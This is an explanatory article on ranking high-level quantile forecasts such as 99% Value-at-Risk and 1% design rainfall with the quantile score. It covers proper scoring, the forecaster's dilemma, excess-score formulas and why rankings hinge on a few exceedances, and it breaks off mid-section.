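# Ranking Quantile Forecasts at High Confidence Levels with Proper Scoring Rules

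## What is a 0.99 quantile forecast, and what does a proper score reward?

A quantile forecast is a number that an uncertain outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. The probability is the level of the forecast, τ for short, and the number itself is q. At level 0.5 the forecast is a median, and the outcome should land above it half the time. At level 0.99 the outcome should land above it one time in a hundred. An observation that does land above the forecast is an exceedance. If F(x) stands for the probability that the outcome is at or below x, the true quantile at level τ is the value q with F(q) = τ. (Discrete outcomes can jump over that equality and need a slightly looser definition, which changes nothing below.)

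People ask for high quantiles when they have to hold something in reserve against a bad case. Banks estimate one every trading day, called Value-at-Risk (VaR). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes VaR as an estimate of how much a set of positions could lose over a given holding period at a given confidence level. The international rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* require a bank that uses its own risk models to compare a one-day VaR at the 99th percentile with its results over the past 250 trading days. A day with a loss larger than the VaR counts as an "exception", the regulator's word for an exceedance. Traders often quote the same number as the 1% quantile of returns, which is the 0.99 quantile of losses with the sign reversed.

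Engineers use the same kind of forecast on a yearly scale. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Australia's weather service estimates design rainfalls from the largest fall recorded in each year. It labels them by annual exceedance probability, the chance that a given year brings at least that much rain. A 1% design rainfall is therefore the 0.99 quantile of the year's heaviest fall over a given duration, and engineers use it to plan floodplains and waterways. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, defines its estimates in the same way, as a depth with a 1-in-N chance of being exceeded in any year. These estimates can be far off. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NOAA Revises Rainfall Qualifying as 100-Year or 1,000-Year Events in Texas* (2018), the agency raised the 100-year rainfall around Houston from 13 inches to 18, and amounts previously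 classed as 100-year events became 25-year events. On the new estimate, the old 0.99 quantile was actually a 0.96 quantile, with an exceedance probability of 4% a year.

Evidence accumulates at different rates in the two uses. A bank sees about 250 outcomes a year, and an accurate forecast should be exceeded on two or three of them. An engineer sees only one annual maximum a year, so an accurate forecast is exceeded once a century on average. A single outcome can't show whether the forecast was good in either case, because a 0.99 forecast allows for occasional exceedances, and an outcome below the forecast is consistent with almost any high forecast. Comparing two forecasters therefore requires a rule that assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, and many such pairs.

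### The quantile score

The usual rule is the quantile score, which also goes by the names pinball, tick and check loss. For a forecast q and an outcome y, it equals

- (1 − τ)(q − y) when y is at or below q,
- τ(y − q) when y is above q.

Lower scores are better. Software for checking forecasts, such as the Python package scores, implements the same two-branch formula (see its manual page, *Quantile Loss (Quantile Score)*). Gneiting (2009) notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the literature on quantile forecasts generally recommends this score.

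If a forecast at level 0.99 is 100 and the outcome is 90, the score is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If the outcome is 110, the score is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Both outcomes are 10 away from the forecast, but the penalty is 99 times as large when the outcome is above it.

The penalty of 0.01 for each unit by which the forecast exceeds the outcome is small, but it discourages enormous forecasts because it applies on nearly every day. Suppose a hundred days bring one outcome of 110 and ninety-nine outcomes below 100. Raising the forecast from 100 to 200 lowers the penalty by 9 units on the day of the 110 (from 9.9 to 0.9) but adds 1 unit on each of the other ninety-nine days, so the total penalty rises by 90 units.

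The same trade-off, for a very small move, shows that the true quantile has the lowest expected score. Raise the forecast from q to q + δ. If the outcome lands at or below q, the forecaster has added to the surplus, and the score grows by (1 − τ)δ. If the outcome lands above the new forecast, the forecaster has reduced the shortfall, and the score shrinks by τδ. Outcomes in the gap between the old forecast and the new one become negligible as δ shrinks. An outcome at or below q has probability F(q), and one above it has probability 1 − F(q), so the expected score changes by

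δ × [(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q))] = δ × [F(q) − τ].

As long as F(q) is smaller than τ, raising the forecast lowers the expected score. When F(q) is larger than τ, raising it does harm. F never decreases as q grows, so the expected score falls until the forecast reaches the true quantile and climbs after that. (If F happens to be flat at τ, a whole stretch of values ties for the minimum. The outcome also needs a finite mean, or the expected score may not exist.)

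Suppose the forecast is 100, but the true probability that the outcome is at or below 100 is 0.98. Raising the forecast by one small unit adds 0.01 to the loss with probability 0.98, which is 0.0098 on average, and subtracts 0.99 with probability 0.02, which is 0.0198 on average, so the expected loss falls. If the true probability is 0.99 instead, the expected increase and decrease are both 0.0099, and the forecaster has no reason to change the forecast.

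The 99-to-1 ratio follows from this balance. Outcomes fall below the true 0.99 quantile ninety-nine times as often as they rise above it, so the score must penalize each unit of shortfall ninety-nine times as heavily as a unit of surplus for the two sides to cancel. Equal penalties would put the balance at the median, and a 9-to-1 ratio would put it at the 0.9 quantile. Using the score doesn't require believing that a shortfall does ninety-nine times as much harm as an equal surplus. If someone's real losses do have that ratio, the 0.99 quantile is also the decision that minimizes their expected loss.

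### Proper and consistent scores

Statisticians use one of two terms for a score under which the honest forecast is best in expectation, depending on what the forecaster submits.

A scoring rule takes a whole predictive distribution. It is *proper* if, when outcomes really come from a distribution G, no other distribution F gets a lower expected score than G does:

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)], with Y drawn from G.

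It is strictly proper if only G reaches the minimum. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) name two popular examples in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The other is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which equals twice the integral of the quantile score over all levels from zero to one.

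A scoring function takes a single number, such as a forecast of the mean or of a quantile. It is *consistent* for that feature of the distribution if reporting the feature's true value minimises the expected score, and strictly consistent if nothing else does. The argument of the last section is a proof that the quantile score is consistent for the τ-quantile. (It belongs to a wider family of scores with the same property.)

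The quantile score is both a consistent scoring function and a proper scoring rule. Gneiting shows that any consistent scoring function can be turned into a proper scoring rule by computing the feature, here the quantile, from the forecaster's distribution and scoring that number. For the 0.99 quantile, the resulting rule is proper but not strictly proper, since two distributions with the same 0.99 quantile get the same score however much they differ elsewhere, including further out in the tail.

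The score has to match the feature being forecast. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price over 100,000 days with two forecasters, a "statistician" who knew the process and reported the true mean each day, and a "pessimist" who always reported 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Absolute error is consistent for the median, which is well below the mean in such a skewed distribution, so the score penalised the statistician for reporting the mean. A forecaster who knew the process and reported the median got 0.86. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) contains the same warning, that a skilful forecast can rank below an ignorant one that predicts no change if the score does not match. A good 0.99 quantile forecast would have a very poor absolute error because it is meant to be far above most outcomes.

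A feature is *elicitable* if at least one strictly consistent scoring function for it exists, and some features have none. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, list means and quantiles as elicitable, but not the variance or expected shortfall (the average outcome given that the quantile is exceeded). If a feature is elicitable and two distributions share a value of it, any mixture of them must share that value too. A distribution fixed at 0 and another fixed at 10 both have variance zero, but a coin toss between them has variance 25, so the variance fails this condition. If two distributions both put 99% of their probability at or below 100, every mixture does too, so the quantile meets it. Expected shortfall is elicitable only as a pair with the matching VaR. A quantile is elicitable on its own at any level below one, including 0.99 and 0.9999,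 so in principle a proper comparison exists at any such level.

### Which days go into the average

Consistency concerns the expected score, which in practice is estimated by the mean score over many cases. Those cases should come from a period that the forecaster did not use for fitting. Forecasters fit many quantile models by minimising the quantile score on past data, so a model's score on the same data mostly measures its flexibility. A model that memorised every past outcome would score zero on those outcomes but be useless for forecasting new ones.

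Lerch and colleagues followed this rule when they compared models for US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. They refitted each model every quarter, using only the data available at the time, and scored its forecasts of later quarters. The more complex models did not always forecast better. For growth one quarter ahead, a simple autoregression, which predicts growth from its own recent values, had a mean CRPS of 0.330, better than the 0.385 of a larger model that also used inflation, unemployment and interest rates. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, and they were probably right.

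A second rule is not to score forecasters only on the days when an extreme occurred. This rule is harder to follow, because breaking it looks like common sense when the interest is in extremes. The public often judges forecasters this way. Lerch and colleagues recall that economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior foresight, and that an Italian court convicted six scientists for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 (a higher court later acquitted them).

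A forecaster who expects to be judged this way does best by exaggerating. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if the extreme does not happen, nobody checks the forecast, and if it does, a forecaster who exaggerated the risk looks brilliant.

 Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

They show the effect in a small simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part, and outcomes overall follow a standard normal distribution. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and uses it correctly. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution. The "extremist" has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

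| Forecaster | Absolute error, all cases | Absolute error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist ranks last by a wide margin over all cases, but first under both scores on the top 5% of outcomes. This reversal requires a fair amount of chance in the outcomes. When the simulation made them highly predictable, the perfect forecaster ranked first on the extreme cases too. Financial losses and annual rainfall maxima are not that predictable.

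For quantiles, we can calculate exactly how much exaggeration gives the best expected score. Gneiting proves that if an evaluator multiplies a consistent score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast becomes the same feature of a different distribution, whose density is proportional to the original density times the weight. Keeping only outcomes above a threshold is the same as giving them a weight of one and all others a weight of zero. So if 0.99 quantile forecasts are scored only on days when the outcome exceeded the true 0.99 quantile, the best report is the 0.99 quantile of those outcomes. Only one in a hundred of the top one in a hundred outcomes exceeds that value, so it is the 0.9999 quantile of the original distribution. For a standard normal outcome, the forecaster should report 3.72 instead of the true 0.99 quantile, 2.33. The balance from the earlier proof no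 longer holds because the evaluator has discarded nearly all the days on which a high forecast is penalized.

The same thing happened with the real economic data. An autoregression with changing parameters and volatility beat the plain one over all quarters. But when Lerch and colleagues kept only the quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, about a tenth of the data, the plain one did better. Stranger still, all four models now seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead.

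Selecting days by the forecast, or by anything else known beforehand, does not cause this problem. A supervisor may, for example, look separately at the days on which a bank's VaR was high. The quantile score at 0.99 puts a heavy weight on exceedances but also avoids the problem, because it penalizes forecasts on days without an exceedance as well.

### First in expectation, second in the sample

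All of this concerns expected scores, which nobody observes. Suppose the true 0.99 quantile of a bank's daily loss is 100 all year. One forecaster reports 100 every day and a rival reports 95. If the days are independent, the probability that no loss exceeds 100 in a year of 250 trading days is 0.99 to the power 250, or about 8%. If the largest loss in such a year is 90, the rival's score is lower by 0.05 every day, and the rival ranks first with a forecast that is too low. More generally, the constant forecast with the lowest mean score over 250 days is the third-largest outcome, however far it is from the true quantile.

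Proper scores for whole distributions have the same problem when they focus on the tail. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a normal forecast with an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. The mixture has the better expected score under every proper score. They then used a version of the CRPS that counts only the range above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, significance tests favoured the mixture less often and the normal more often. Once the threshold is above the largest observation, the data no longer affect the score, and the forecast with less probability above the threshold scores better.

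## What happens to the expected score as the level approaches one?

The probability of ranking the worse of two forecasters first depends partly on the gap between their expected scores, which is small at high levels. As τ approaches one, the expected score of a perfect forecast shrinks towards zero, and so does the expected penalty for missing the true quantile by a given amount.

### The lowest expected score

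The two branches of the quantile score fit into one line:

S(q, y) = (1 − τ)(q − y) + max(y − q, 0).

When the outcome is at or below the forecast, the second term is zero and the first is the small penalty for a surplus. When the outcome is above the forecast, the second term is the full shortfall, y − q, and the first is negative, so they sum to τ(y − q).

The first term applies every day and the second only on days with an exceedance. Without exceedances, only the first term counts, which is why the lower forecast won in the bank's quiet year. *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles* (Gandy, Jana and Veraart, 2020) calls this a shortcoming of the score for very high quantiles.

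Let m be the mean of the outcome. The expected score of a forecast q is then

(1 − τ)(q − m) + E[max(Y − q, 0)].

Now let the forecast be the true quantile, Q. An outcome exceeds Q with probability 1 − τ, and the average of the outcomes that do so is the expected shortfall, ES. The average overshoot on those days is ES − Q, so the second term equals (1 − τ)(ES − Q). (*Statistical Learning of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2022) has the same identity, solved for ES.) The two Qs cancel, and the lowest expected score that any forecast can reach is

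(1 − τ)(ES − m).

Even a perfect forecaster has a positive expected score. The score is proportional to the gap between the average bad case and the average case, multiplied by the probability of a bad case.

If the mean is finite, the lowest expected score goes to zero as τ approaches one. The term (1 − τ)m goes to zero because 1 − τ does. The term (1 − τ)ES also goes to zero, even though ES rises with the level and may rise without limit. This is because (1 − τ)ES is the portion of the mean that comes from outcomes above Q, which vanishes as Q moves up the tail.

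### The cost of a wrong forecast

The excess score is the difference between the expected score of a forecast and this minimum. The last section showed that raising a forecast by a small amount δ changes its expected score by δ[F(q) − τ]. Adding up these changes all the way from Q to q gives

excess score = ∫ [F(t) − τ] dt, from t = Q to t = q.

The integral is positive on both sides of Q. Below Q, the integrand is negative, but the integral runs from a higher limit to a lower one, so the two negative signs cancel. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) derives the integral. Conformal prediction is a method for giving prediction ranges a guaranteed coverage.

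*Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for Value-at-Risk that is easier to picture. Restated for the upper tail of losses instead of the lower tail of returns, the formula gives the excess score as the probability that the outcome lands between Q and q, multiplied by the average distance from q to those outcomes.

To see why only this gap matters, suppose the forecast q is too high. Its score is slightly higher than Q's on every day without an exceedance, and much lower on days when the outcome is above both forecasts. If every outcome above Q were also above q, these differences would cancel exactly on average. For an outcome y in the gap, the reduction in score is smaller by q − y, and this shortfall is the excess score.

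At level 0.99, at most 1% of outcomes lie above Q. An overestimate therefore worsens the expected score by at most 0.01 per unit of error, however large the error is. An underestimate can worsen it by more per unit, because far more outcomes lie below Q than above it.

For small errors the integral has a simple approximation. Let f be the density of the outcome. Close to Q, F(t) − τ is roughly f(Q)(t − Q), and integrating that gives

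excess score ≈ ½ f(Q)(q − Q)².

Doubling a small error thus quadruples the excess score. Chen and Li (2025), in *Colorful Pinball*, give this expansion with its remainder, which is one sixth of the slope of the density (at some point between Q and q) times the cube of the error. The density normally slopes downwards in an upper tail, so the excess score is smaller than the approximation suggests for overestimates and larger for underestimates. *A Unified Theory* also has a version without a remainder, in which the excess score is at least ½L(q − Q)² if the density is at least L everywhere between Q and q.

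The density at a high quantile is usually small, simply because there is little probability left up there. It helps to separate that from the shape of the tail. Define the tail hazard h as f(Q) divided by 1 − τ. The approximation becomes

excess score ≈ ½ (1 − τ) h (q − Q)².

The hazard h is the relative rate at which the exceedance probability falls as the forecast rises. If h is 0.5, raising a 0.99 quantile forecast by 0.1 cuts the exceedance probability by about 5%, from 1% to 0.95%. The factor 1 − τ shrinks the excess score in the same way for every distribution. The hazard can fall, stay constant or rise with the level, so the excess score can shrink faster than 1 − τ, at the same rate, or more slowly.

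### An exponential tail

The formulas for the lowest expected score and the excess score come from the literature. The limit at level one and the scores, hazards and percentages in the examples below are calculated here from those formulas.

The exponential distribution with mean 1 is the simplest case, since its hazard is 1 at every level. The probability of an outcome above x is e^(−x), so the true quantile Q is −ln(1 − τ). *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) shows that the expected shortfall of an exponential distribution equals the quantile plus the mean at every level. ES − m therefore equals Q, and the lowest expected score is (1 − τ)Q, which is 0.230 at level 0.9, 0.0461 at 0.99 and 0.0069 at 0.999.

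For a forecast with error δ = q − Q, the integral gives an excess score of

(1 − τ)(e^(−δ) − 1 + δ).

A forecast that is 0.5 too high has an excess score of (1 − τ) × 0.1065, and one that is 0.5 too low has an excess score of (1 − τ) × 0.1487. The quadratic approximation gives (1 − τ) × 0.125 for both. The asymmetry grows with the error. At level 0.99, a forecast that is 2 too high has an excess score of 0.011, while one 2 too low has 0.044, almost four times as much.

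When the exceedance probability falls by a factor of ten, so does the excess score. The lowest expected score falls more slowly because the quantile Q rises. For a forecast 0.5 too high, the excess score therefore falls from 4.6% of the lowest expected score at level 0.9 to 2.3% at 0.99 and 1.5% at 0.999. For a forecast 0.5 too low, it falls from 6.5% to 3.2% and 2.2% at the same levels.

The error can also be calculated from the excess score. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (2011) proves general inequalities that, in the standard case, bound the error of a quantile forecast by a constant times the square root of its excess score. In the exponential example, if a method's forecasts are too high and its excess score is 0.001, they are too high by 0.14 at level 0.9, 0.48 at 0.99, and 1.84 at 0.999. A small excess score is therefore much weaker evidence of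 a good forecast at 0.999 than at 0.9.

### Heavier and lighter tails

In a Pareto distribution that starts at 1, the probability of an outcome above x is x^(−a), so a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The density at the quantile Q is a(1 − τ)/Q, which falls as the level τ rises because 1 − τ shrinks and Q grows. The hazard at Q is a/Q, which goes to zero as τ approaches one.

The normal distribution, by contrast, has a hazard that keeps rising. For a standard normal outcome, the formulas in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) give ES as the density at the quantile divided by 1 − τ. The mean is zero, so the lowest expected score is the density at the quantile.

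The table compares the three tails, with a = 3 for the Pareto distribution.

| Distribution | Level | True quantile | Tail hazard | Lowest expected score | Excess score if 0.5 too high | Excess as share of lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.9 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0.230 | 0.0107 | 4.6% |
| Exponential | 0.99 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 0.0461 | 0.00107 | 2.3% |
| Exponential | 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.0069 | 0.00011 | 1.5% |
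| Pareto | 0.9 | 2.15 | 1.39 | 0.173 | 0.0132 | 7.6% |
| Pareto | 0.99 | 4.64 | 0.65 | 0.0546 | 0.00071 | 1.3% |
| Pareto | 0.999 | 10.00 | 0.30 | 0.0135 | 0.00004 | 0.3% |
| Normal | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.175 | 0.0176 | 10.0% |
| Normal | 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.0267 | 0.0023 | 8.7% |
| Normal | 0.999 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 0.0034 | 0.00026 | 7.8% |

Between levels 0.9 and 0.999, the excess score falls by a factor of 100 for the exponential tail, about 380 for the Pareto tail and about 67 for the normal tail. The fall is smallest for the normal tail because the normal distribution has a rising hazard.

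The last column assumes that forecasters make errors of the same absolute size at every level. An error of 0.5 is 23% of the Pareto quantile at level 0.9 but only 5% at 0.999. If the forecast is instead always 10% too high, the Pareto shares are 1.6%, 1.1% and 1.0%, and they level off just below 0.9%. For the exponential distribution, the shares rise from 1.1% to 2.0% and 2.8%. Real methods often make larger errors at higher levels, where they have less data. The excess score may or may not shrink relative to the lowest score, though it shrinks in absolute terms in all of these examples.

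The lowest expected score also falls more slowly when the tail is very heavy. With a = 1.1, a Pareto outcome has a mean of 11, and the lowest expected score is 7.8 at level 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and still 5.9 at 0.999. It drops below 1 only when the exceedance probability falls to a few in a trillion. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, as Norton and colleagues note, and so is the expected score.

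### Errors in the exceedance probability

Users of a 0.99 quantile often care less about its error in dollars or millimetres than about how often outcomes exceed it. Chen and Li note that, for a given small forecast error, the squared error in the exceedance probability is proportional to the square of the density at the quantile, but the excess score is proportional to the density itself. They conclude that the ordinary score gives too little weight to cases where this density is high, because a small forecast error there causes a large error in the exceedance probability. They therefore multiply each case's score by an estimate of the density.

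This relation means that even a serious error in probability can have a modest effect on the score. Suppose a forecaster reports the 0.98 quantile as the 0.99 quantile, so that exceedances happen twice as often as they should. The expected score is then 6.7% above the minimum for the exponential distribution, 7.4% for the Pareto distribution with a = 3, and 4.6% for the normal. A bank that made this error would average five exceedances in a year of 250 trading days instead of 2.5.

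Differences of this size are typical in finance. In Bauer's simulations, the expected scores of misspecified models were between 101% and 110% of the true model's. Bauer reports that these ratios match the ratios of average scores in several published comparisons.

One of Bauer's examples is a $1,000,000 portfolio whose daily returns follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The true VaR at the 0.99 level is $26,147. A normal model with the same variance gives $22,995, which is 12% too low. Applying the excess-score formula to the two return distributions shows that losses would exceed the normal model's VaR on 1.5% of days. Yet the model's expected score, measured on returns, is only about 2% above the minimum. The example supports Bauer's warning that very similar expected scores need not come from very similar forecasts.

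### Dividing the score by 1 − τ

If the scores are small because of a factor 1 − τ, an obvious response is to divide by it. The result is

S(q, y)/(1 − τ) = q + max(y − q, 0)/(1 − τ) − y.

The expected value of the first two terms is the function that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced to help investors choose portfolios with a low expected shortfall. They proved that its minimum over q is ES, reached when q is the VaR. The last term, −y, does not depend on the forecast and lowers the expected value by m. The minimum of the rescaled score is therefore ES − m, which matches the formula above.

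In *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning*, Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2025) call the expected value of this rescaled score the normalized Koenker-Bassett error. They too give its minimum as the outcome's expected shortfall minus the outcome's mean.

Squared error has the same structure. The mean minimises expected squared error, and the variance is the minimum. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls such a minimiser and minimum a Bayes pair and gives ES and VaR as a typical example from risk management. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) notes that the proof of their joint elicitability relies on VaR being the minimiser of an expected score and ES being its minimum.

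After the division by 1 − τ, the expected scores no longer shrink to zero. In the exponential example, the lowest expected score becomes 2.30, 4.61 and 6.91 at the three levels, and a forecast 0.5 too high has an excess score of 0.1065 at every level. However, the division only changes the units. At level 0.99, it multiplies every score by 100, so the average score difference between two methods and its standard error both become 100 times as large. The ranking and the number of observations needed to separate the methods stay the same. Rockafellar and Uryasev remark that one could just as well minimise their function multiplied by 1 − τ, and that this might even be better numerically when 1 − τ is small.

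The factor does matter when an evaluator averages scores over several levels. The CRPS, for example, involves no such division. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, a perfect forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.5, and the top 1% of levels, those above 0.99, contribute only about 0.0005 of that, or 0.1%.

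## Why does a ranking at 0.99 turn on a handful of observations?

Most of the score difference between two forecasts is known before any outcome is observed. If a is the lower forecast and b the higher, the one-line formula for the score gives b an extra penalty of (1 − τ)(b − a) every day, whatever the outcome. This penalty is offset only on days when the outcome is above a. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, splits the difference in the same way and shows that it deviates from a value known in advance only on exceedance days. At level 0.99 these days are rare, so the ranking depends on only a few observations.

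### Counting exceedances

Suppose that both forecasts stay constant over n observations and that no observation falls between them. Let k be the number of observations above both. Each of these overshoots the lower forecast by b − a more than it overshoots the higher one. The total score of the higher forecast minus that of the lower one is therefore

(b − a) × [n(1 − τ) − k].

The higher forecast wins only if k is greater than n(1 − τ), the expected number of exceedances for a correct forecast. The size of the exceedances doesn't affect the ranking, so an outcome just above b counts as much as one a hundred times larger.

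When forecasts of 4 and 5 at level 0.99 are compared over 100 daily observations, n(1 − τ) is 1. If no observation exceeds either forecast, the lower forecast is ahead by 1 point in total. If one observation exceeds both, the forecasts tie, because the higher one's loss is 0.01 larger on each of 99 days and 0.99 smaller on the remaining day. If two observations exceed both, the higher forecast is ahead by 1 point.

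The binomial distribution gives the probability of each result if the observations are independent.

| True exceedance rate | Better in expectation | No exceedance: lower wins | One: tie | Two or more: higher wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Lower | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1% | Neither | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 2% | Higher | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

In the middle row, every value from 4 to 5 is a true 0.99 quantile, so the two forecasts have the same expected score. The lower one still ranks first more often. In the last row, outcomes exceed both forecasts twice as often as they should. The higher forecast is better, but it ranks first in only 60% of samples.

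An observation y between the lower forecast a and the higher forecast b counts as (y − a)/(b − a) of an exceedance, so one halfway between them counts as a half. The rule then holds with this weighted count in place of k.

Real forecasts also change from day to day, so each day counts in proportion to the gap between the two forecasts. Bauer points out that changing volatility scales the score differences up and down. Suppose one model's forecasts are higher than another's by 1 on 200 calm days and by 5 on 50 turbulent days. With no exceedances, the higher forecasts' total loss is 0.01 × (200 + 250) = 4.5 greater. A single turbulent day on which the observation exceeds both forecasts reduces this difference by 5 and puts the higher forecasts ahead, whereas four such exceedances on calm days reduce it by only 4 and leave them behind.

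The counts in real comparisons are about this small. Coelho compared six standard risk models in pairs on seven stock indices, over 250-day windows. At the 0.99 level, the median window had four days on which the loss exceeded at least one of the pair's two VaR forecasts. At the 0.975 level, it had nine. These counts are somewhat higher than correct forecasts would produce, partly because several models' VaR forecasts were too low.

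### When every forecast lies above the data

With no exceedances, k is zero and the lower of two forecasts scores better, as in the bank's quiet year. Gandy and colleagues show that, for any number of forecasts without exceedances, each one's total score is 1 − τ times its total surplus over the observations, so the lowest forecast scores best whatever the true quantile is.

Annual data often contain no observation above the true 0.99 quantile. The probability that fifty independent annual maxima all stay below it is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%. When that happens, any forecast between the highest value on record and the true quantile scores better than the true quantile does.

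The rule also determines which constant forecast scores best in hindsight. As a constant forecast is raised from a low value, its total score improves until no more than n(1 − τ) observations remain above it. That point is the sample quantile. With 250 observations at level 0.99, it is the third-largest observation, because n(1 − τ) is 2.5 and only two observations lie above the third-largest. With exactly 100 observations, every value from the second-largest to the largest ties. With fewer than 100, n(1 − τ) is below one and the best constant forecast is the sample maximum. Scoring 0.99 forecasts on fifty annual maxima therefore in effect rewards forecasts for being close to the largest of them.

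The sample quantile is a noisy estimate of the true quantile. For independent observations from any continuous distribution, the third-largest of 250 has a true exceedance probability between about 0.33% and 2.5% in nine samples out of ten. The forecast that would have scored best in a given year could therefore have a true exceedance probability of a third of the intended 1%, or two and a half times it.

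Gandy and colleagues showed in a simulation how badly this can turn out. They drew samples of 7,500 observations, which they liken to fifty years of daily rainfall in a 150-day season, and set the target quantile so high that a sample would contain an average of 0.5 observations above it. They compared twenty predictors, all of which fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold. The predictors differed in how many of the largest observations they used. The researchers chose the predictor with the best quantile score on the sample and measured how far its prediction was from the true quantile.

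In one heavy-tailed case, where the true quantile is about 253, the chosen prediction had a root mean squared error of 473. Picking one of the twenty predictors at random gave 283, and taking the median of their predictions gave 143. Predictions that were too low can't have caused an error of 473, since none could be more than 253 below the truth. The likely cause is that the score favors predictions near the largest observation in the sample. When n(1 − τ) is 0.5, a single observation above two forecasts is enough to give the higher one the better score. Heavy-tailed samples occasionally contain an enormous observation, and a few such samples probably account for most of the average error.

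With a bounded tail, choosing a predictor by score rather than at random made little difference (an error of 0.012 versus 0.013). But the median of the predictions had a smaller error than the predictor chosen by score in six of the seven simulated distributions. The researchers also fitted and scored the predictors on the same sample, a separate problem discussed below. Their answer is to score the methods at less extreme levels.

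### A year of trading days

A bank's year is a more favourable case, with 2.5 expected exceedances, but the number still varies a lot. If days are independent, the probability is 8% for none, 20% for one, 26% for two, 21% for three and 13% for four. BIS publishes a table of such probabilities for supervisors, which gives an accurate model a 6.7% chance of exactly five exceedances.

When no observation falls between two forecasts, a third exceedance moves the higher one from second place to first. If the true exceedance rate is 1%, the lower forecast ranks first 54% of the time, even though the two are equally good in expectation.

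Now suppose one forecast is truly worse. Outcomes again follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, whose 0.99 quantile is 4.61. One forecaster reports that value every day, and a rival reports 4.11, 0.5 too low. The probability of an outcome above 4.11 is 0.01 × e^0.5, or 1.65%, so we expect about 4.1 such outcomes in a year. Each counts as one if it is above 4.61 and as a fraction if it is between 4.11 and 4.61. The rival wins if the weighted count is below 2.5.

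If at most two outcomes exceed 4.11, the weighted count can't reach 2.5, so the rival wins. If three or more do, the result depends on where in the gap the outcomes fall. The amount by which an outcome above 4.11 exceeds it again follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the probabilities are easy to calculate.

| Outcomes above 4.11 in the year | Probability | Chance that the rival wins | Contribution |
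|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 21.8% | 100% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 56% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 17% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 6 or more | 23.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The contributions add up to 36%, so a forecast that is exceeded 65% more often than it should be beats the true quantile in just over one year in three.

The same calculation for a forecast that is 0.5 too high gives 31%. The low forecast wins more often, even though its larger losses make its expected penalty about 40% higher. An evaluator who sees only one year is therefore somewhat more likely to wrongly favour the forecast that understates the risk.

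The expected difference in score is small compared with the effect of one event. Over 250 days, the forecast of 4.11 should score 0.37 points worse in total than the true quantile of 4.61. One additional outcome above 4.61 changes that difference by 0.5 points.

### Long leads that end in a day

The rival can also look convincingly better for a while. Its score is better by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 on any day when the outcome is at or below 4.11, which happens on more than 98% of days. When the outcome is above 4.61, its score is worse by 0.495, which cancels the lead built over 99 of those days.

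In about half of all runs, no outcome exceeds 4.11 in the first 41 days, and the rival leads throughout. After a year without such an outcome, it leads by 1.25 points, and overturning that lead takes three exceedances. A plot of the running total would rise steadily in favour of the worse forecast, interrupted by sudden drops.

Bauer describes the same mechanism in finance. In the $1,000,000 portfolio example, the normal model's VaR is $3,152 below the true one. The normal model therefore scores $31.52 better than the true model on every day when the loss stays below the normal model's VaR, and about $3,120 worse on a day when the loss exceeds both forecasts. Bauer concludes that the true model scores better on only a tiny fraction of days, and finds in simulations that the average score difference frequently has the wrong sign.

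The end date of a comparison can change the ranking. An evaluation that stops the week before a market crash may rank the less cautious model first, but rank it last if extended by a week, even though the models have not changed. A long run of daily wins by the lower forecast is weak evidence in its favour, because a forecast that is too low would also produce such a run.

### Scores computed on the fitting data

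A proper score can also rank the true quantile poorly even when exceedances are plentiful. For example, the sample quantile always scores at least as well as the true quantile on the observations used to calculate it.

In *A high-frequency approach to Realized Risk Measures*, Gatta, Lillo and Mazzarisi (2025) estimate each day's VaR from price changes within that day, rather than forecasting it the day before. They tested several versions on simulated ten-year series, for which the true quantile is known, and compared the estimates with it. They also computed the quantile score of every method and of the true quantile.

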